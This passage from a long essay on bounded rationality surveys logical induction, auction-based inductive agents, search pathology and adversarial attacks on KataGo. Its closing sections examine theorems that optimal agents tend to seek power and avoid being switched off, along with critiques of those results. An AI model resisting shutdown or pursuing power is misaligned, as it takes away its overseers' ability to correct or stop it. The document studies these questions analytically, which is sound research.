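Let the $5 be worth 0.5 and the $10 be worth 1. Suppose the market price for the value of taking the $10 is only 0.3. A trader who knows this is too low can pay 0.3 for whatever the agent gets if it takes the $10, with a refund if it takes the $5. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.3 and takes the $5, so the trader gets a refund. The same thing can happen every day, and the false price persists because nobody can profit from correcting it. An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior gets stuck similarly, because it never observes what would happen if it left its favoured policy.

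The agent could occasionally take a random action, so that some of these bets pay out. Garrabrant finds this unsatisfactory, as do Oesterheld and colleagues. Random trials can also mislead an agent whose behaviour others predict, as in the security guard example.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns updateless decision theory, which picks the plan that looked best before the evidence arrived. Suppose a predictor will ask you for $100 if a certain digit of π is odd. If the digit is even, she will give you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid. Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Once you know the digit is odd, paying only loses money. If the predictor had tossed a coin instead, you could go back to the probabilities you had before the toss. To ignore the digit, a logical inductor would have to go back to its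 prices from an earlier day, which also leave out everything else it has worked out since, including what each plan would lead to.

Logical induction doesn't solve the problem of logical counterfactuals either. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly have said what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, one can use the proof to derive any statement from that supposition in standard logic. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor's answers to be reasonable while the question is open, but they have no theorem that guarantees this.

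### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by never asking what an untaken action would have earned. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks one of a finite set of options, announces an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, each a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking its recommended option.

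A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If *e*ₜ is its estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ is its reward, then

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

The second condition is called coverage. A hypothesis outpromises the agent when it promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must justify its continued rejection of the hypothesis by testing it again and again, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit.

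Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always predicts 0 never overestimates, and one that always predicts 1 is never outpromised. To meet both, an agent must find options that earn as much as the highest reliable promise.

The promises are necessary because an agent that only compared average rewards could be misled by unfair tests. Suppose each option is a number, which is also its reward. One policy always takes the largest number, and another takes the smallest number above ½ if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy on the options 0.1 and 0.4 and the second on 0.6 and 0.9, the second policy earns more, 0.6 against 0.4. With promises, the first policy would promise 0.9 on the options 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent couldn't keep rejecting that promise without testing it.

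#### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis has a wealth, which starts at zero, and it receives a small allowance each round.
2. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
3. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

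Suppose the hypothesis Boaster promises 0.9 for an option that yields only 0.2, and the hypothesis Steady promises 0.5 for an option that yields 0.5. Boaster has a wealth of 2 and Steady has 1. Ignoring allowances, the auction goes as follows.

| Round | Boaster's wealth | Boaster's bid | Steady's bid | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
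| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The allowances give Boaster further chances. One suitable rule gives the *i*th hypothesis on the list 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. If Boaster is first on the list, it must save another 0.3 before it can outbid Steady again. After a test in round 1,000, the next two come at about rounds 1,350 and 1,820. The tests never stop, but they take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

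The allowances also limit overestimation. A hypothesis can overpay only with money it has received, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. Under this rule, the total allowance is about 24 after a million rounds, which limits the average overestimate to about 0.000024 per round.

#### The computing cost

The agent needs somewhat more computation than the hypotheses it evaluates. If the hypotheses are allowed on the order of *g*(*t*) steps in round *t*, the agent needs *g*(*t*) times a factor that grows without limit, though the factor can grow as slowly as the designers choose.

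The agent needs more computation than the hypotheses. If both had the same limit, a hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take that option, so it would never test the hypothesis and would fail the coverage condition.

### Repeated bets on π

Suppose that in round *t* the agent can either bet on the 2ᵗth binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0, or take a sure amount *x*ₜ. By round 333, the digit is more remote than the 10¹⁰⁰th. If nobody can predict these digits better than chance with the available computation, the two conditions determine what the agent learns:

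1. One hypothesis always takes the sure amount and promises exactly that. It never breaks its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After some round, the agent's estimate is always at least *x*ₜ.
2. Another always takes the bet and promises 0.49. It earns 0.5 on average in tests, so its record improves by about 0.01 per test, and the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the agent's estimate is at least ½.
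3. The agent doesn't overestimate, so on average it must really earn at least the larger of ½ and *x*ₜ.
4. Without a way to predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the bet in nearly all rounds where *x*ₜ is below ½ and the sure amount in nearly all rounds where it is above.

If the sure amount alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, always taking it earns 0.45 on average and always betting earns 0.5. The agent learns to bet when the sure amount is 0.3 and to take the sure amount when it is 0.6, which earns 0.55 on average. It has learned to value each digit at ½, although every digit is either 0 or 1. A hypothesis that predicted 0.7 for the bet would overestimate the reward by an average of about 0.2 per test, so the agent could safely reject it.

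This example applies two general theorems. If an efficient hypothesis can identify an option with at least a certain reward in each decision, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. The agent's long-run average reward is also at least an option's mean reward if that option's rewards look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. Nobody has proved that the digits of π look random in this sense. If some efficient method could predict them, a hypothesis that used it would promise a reward of 1 whenever the digit was 1, and the agent would learn to follow that hypothesis.

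### Repeated Adversarial Offers

The same reasoning works when the agent faces the Adversarial Offer in every round. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises its reward of ½ is always accurate, so the agent must earn at least ½ on average in the long run. Since the risky option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that promises 1 for the risky option falls short by 1 in every test.

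Many theories of learning instead require an agent's average regret to approach zero. A deterministic agent can't meet that standard here, because whenever it takes the safe option for ½, the risky option would have yielded 1 to someone who could take it without changing the program's choice.

An agent that can randomise unpredictably can lower its regret, but sometimes only by getting less reward. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the agent takes the first of two options with probability *p*. The first option gives a reward of ¼ + *p*/2, and the second gives *p*/4 more than the first.

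| Policy | Reward | What the other option would pay | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first option | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Always take the second option | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Minimising regret leads to the second policy, which earns a third as much as the first. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option, just as it learns to leave the visible $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. Its choices in such cases generally match those of evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would object that the second option never pays less than the first, so the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents doesn't settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory.

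Two of these agents can also learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone. This includes mutual cooperation in the version where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1. In their construction, each agent tests hypotheses that recommend defecting only in rounds when the other agent also defects, so defecting yields 1 in every test, even if a hypothesis predicts 3.

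The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. It also allows patterns that are barely better than mutual defection, and cooperation depends on the two agents coordinating their tests.

### What the theory leaves out

The guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent could choose badly in each of the first billion rounds and still meet both conditions, so the theory doesn't help someone decide whether to take a single bet on a digit of π.

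Under this theory, the agent also judges each choice only by its immediate reward. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 but reduces every later reward to at most 0.1, while another gives 0.5 and has no later effects. The agent would learn to prefer the first option.

The agent also has to receive each reward before the next round so that it can learn from it, but by round 100 somebody would have to compute a digit of π beyond the 10³⁰th to settle the bet. A logical inductor can wait much longer for proofs, and in the meantime its traders can profit from inconsistent prices.

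Oesterheld and colleagues hold that there can be no theory of how best to use a fixed amount of computing, such as ten hours on a particular machine, on any given problem. This claim is compatible with Russell and Subramanian's proof that a given machine has a best program for a given set of environments, because that proof doesn't give a general way to find the program.

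## Whether coming closer to the ideal makes an agent better

Since nobody has a general way to find the best program, designers have to build approximations. They disagree about whether a theory of the ideal decision helps them do so.

Soares and Fallenstein think that someone who can't state what the best decision is in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice. They don't trust testing alone. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, and it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated board wouldn't have revealed this. A powerful AI system could also meet situations that its programmers didn't imagine, so Soares and Fallenstein want a theoretical reason to expect good decisions there.

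Russell and Subramanian believe, but admit they can't prove, that designs aimed at calculative rationality may be poor starting points for limited machines. They cite Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

These views are partly compatible, because a definition of the best decision can be used to judge programs without specifying how they should work. Russell and Subramanian used expected utility as such a standard to compare mail sorters. It is harder to say whether a program that resembles the ideal more closely will also make better decisions.

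### The theory of the second best

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) gives a general reason to doubt that coming closer to the ideal makes an agent better. If an optimum requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others can make things worse. For example, an efficient economy needs both competition and a price on pollution. If a government can't put a price on pollution, breaking up a polluting monopoly may do harm, because the competing firms will produce more and pollute more.

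The same thing can happen to the courier who had no time to process ten thousand sensor readings. The readings imply a 0.4 probability of a jam, but the courier uses the normal figure of 0.2. Suppose the courier also thinks the motorway takes 120 minutes in a jam, when it actually takes 80. The back road still takes 45 minutes.

| Probability used | Jam time used | Estimated motorway average | Route chosen | True average for that route |
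|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (wrong) | 120 (wrong) | 48 | Back road | 45 |
| 0.2 (wrong) | 80 (right) | 40 | Motorway | 50 |
| 0.4 (right) | 120 (wrong) | 66 | Back road | 45 |
| 0.4 (right) | 80 (right) | 50 | Back road | 45 |

At first the two errors cancel. Correcting only the jam time makes the courier's beliefs more accurate but the journey five minutes longer on average. Correcting only the probability does no harm. Lipsey and Lancaster's theory therefore shows that a partial improvement can make the outcome worse, but not that it usually will.

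The philosopher Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) argues that getting closer to an ideal of rationality is worthwhile when it brings more of the benefits that make the ideal valuable. For probabilities, these benefits include accuracy and protection against Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, although the two should add up to 1. We can measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors.

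| Rain | No rain | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't | Sure loss on a pair of $1 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | $0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 | $0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | None |

Lowering both probabilities equally improves accuracy at every step, whether or not it rains. Lowering only the probability of rain also makes the two consistent, but it makes them less accurate if it rains. Lowering both equally still doesn't improve every decision. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the probability of rain is above 0.55 will now leave it at home and may get wet.

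An agent can also do well with a method very different from the ideal calculation. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi discuss tallying, which counts the reasons for and against an option without weighting them and often works well on new problems. Another shortcut compares two options on their most important feature and moves to the next feature only if they tie. If the features are yes-or-no and have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, this always picks the same option as adding up each option's weights, because each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones.

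### Games in which deeper search gives worse moves

Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, searching deeper makes a program more likely to choose a bad move, even though a program that searches every line to the end plays perfectly. Nau called this pathology. In one such game, two players take turns dividing a board of randomly placed 1s and 0s and discarding part of it, until only one square remains. That square determines the winner.

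A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose every position offers two moves, and 38% of positions are lost for the player whose turn it is. A program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, guesses who is winning in each position it reaches, and works backwards from those guesses. Each guess has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| Moves searched ahead | Chance of misjudging the starting position |
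|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The program must evaluate both of those positions correctly to recognise this, so after one step it mistakes a lost position for a won one with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Its error rate on won positions is only about 7%, but this doesn't offset the extra errors on lost ones.

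Searching to the end would remove the errors, because the program would use real results instead of guesses, but searching part of the way only gives it more guesses to combine. The program does worse because it treats those guesses as facts. An agent that knew how unreliable they were could ignore them, which is why the expected value of a computation is never negative, leaving aside the time and other resources it uses.

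In most real games, searching deeper improves play. Ken Thompson's experiments in the early 1980s found that the chess computer Belle played much better when it searched deeper. Nau found that pathology, where looking further ahead leads to worse decisions, disappeared in a version of the artificial board game where neighbouring positions had similar values, as they often do in chess. But *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (Nau and colleagues, 2010) found pathology in some situations in chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle.

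### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for anyone to compute perfect play. KataGo, an open-source program, is much stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program for the sole purpose of beating it:

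1. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. When planning a move, it used KataGo's neural network to predict the replies.
3. It started against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. Human experts have learned this method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

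Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was extra training that KataGo's developers had given the program on positions from the attack. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. All three defences worked well against the original attacker, but newly trained attackers beat them. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article from the research institute FAR.AI, gives further results for the first defence. In the table, visits measure how much the defending program searches before each move.

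| Defending program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
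| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the winning attacks in the table were variants of the ring trick. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer advised against reading much into the differences between variants. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and so loses a much larger fight. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

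More search helped KataGo, unlike the programs in Nau's games, but it didn't remove the weakness. The attacks show that there are two ways to measure how far a program is from optimal play: its results against ordinary opponents, where KataGo is outstanding, and its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against it than against perfect play. By the second measure, the poker strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed is almost perfect. KataGo's exploitability was very high, although nobody can calculate it exactly.

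Training may explain the difference. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that it rarely explored positions with rings because its opponent played the same way it did. They found that defending against any one fixed attack was easy, so training against a much wider range of attacks might work. Their results cover programs up to 2024 and don't show that a robust Go program is impossible.

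### Whether human-like AI can be learned from data

KataGo fell short of perfect play, but some researchers argue that machine learning can't even approximate ordinary human behaviour. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer with perfect data about what people do in different situations. The engineer may use any learning method, and needs to find a program that responds as a person might only slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no fast method can do this reliably:

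1. Start with a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. Someone receives examples of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either a small, efficient program can predict every answer, or no small program can do noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to tell which.
2. Suppose a fast learning method could solve the engineer's problem.
3. Give that method the examples from Hirahara's problem, and test the program it produces on new examples.
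4. If the program does better than chance, the answers are predictable. If it doesn't, even after many attempts, they almost certainly aren't.
5. The learning method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible if NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, including ones that use randomness.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which seem human-like in casual tests but behave differently from people in very many situations.

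Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in step 3. The examples in Hirahara's problem can come from almost any source, while the engineer's examples come from people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on examples from a contrived source. Guerzhoy points out that, by the same argument, it would be intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones, or to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012.

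Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For instance, chess players nearly always make legal moves. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. Such a proof might use people's ability to follow algorithms with unpredictable results, such as encrypting a message, though people usually need pen and paper for this, and the task may become easy to learn if the data include the intermediate steps.

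Guerzhoy's objection is correct. The theorem concerns the hardest cases in a large family of learning problems, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI can be learned. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the exchange as an example of how stating an argument formally can expose its flaws.

Trained systems have since done things that are hard to reconcile with calling them decoys. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that an amateur researcher, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem about sets of whole numbers, and that the AI supplied the main idea. Language models had solved many other decades-old mathematical problems in the months before the article appeared in June. These results show that a system trained on data can reason extremely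 well without being a faithful copy of a human mind. They are consistent with the theorem, which concerns imitating people, because few people could have produced these proofs and doing so isn't typical human behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because no model can capture systems as complex as people and their surroundings. They dismiss rising test scores partly because questions leak into the training data. Leaks can't explain a solution to a previously unsolved mathematical problem, but mathematics has fixed rules and checkable answers, so success there doesn't directly answer their point about open-ended environments. Still, an agent may not need a complete model of its environment to act well, just as the courier can choose a sensible road without a model of every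 driver in the city.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Some theorems apply to trained agents automatically. Training produces a program, so if no program can solve the halting problem, no trained agent can either. Theorems about what optimal agents do are harder to apply. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a well-known result of this kind about Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state *s* as

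$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here the reward function *R* gives each state a reward, and *V*\* is the most reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. The formula leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, averages over possible reward functions, and converts the result to a reward per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

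Suppose an agent can choose which of four states to stay in forever, and one of them is being switched off. We can assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states in 24 ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of them, so the optimal policy avoids it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function make it optimal to keep more options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this to three quarters for a small environment like the one above.

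Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to trained agents for later work. One way to do so is to show that an agent is close enough to optimal. With rewards of 1 to 4, any agent whose long-run average reward is always less than 1 below the best must end up in the same state as the optimal agent. But an agent that does well on average across situations can still fall well short of optimal in some of them, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

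Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent only has to be retargetable, not close to optimal. Retargetable means roughly that changing a setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect it from one outcome to others. Suppose an agent goes to the state with the highest reward only 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four states at random. Averaged over the 24 arrangements, it still avoids being switched off three quarters of the time.

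That fraction gives equal weight to every arrangement of rewards, so it isn't the probability that a real system will resist being switched off. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and they can reward an agent for allowing itself to be switched off.

A trained agent may also pursue something other than its reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Someone who expected it to follow the optimal policy for opening chests would not have predicted this.

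Thorstad's main objection is that power may be useful for most of an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI systems would disempower humanity, one would have to show that they would pursue power even if it had that result. In the four-state example, the agent only avoids being switched off, and there is nobody to take power from.

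Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, but Thorstad's distinction between power that is useful and power that is pursued doesn't depend on that answer.
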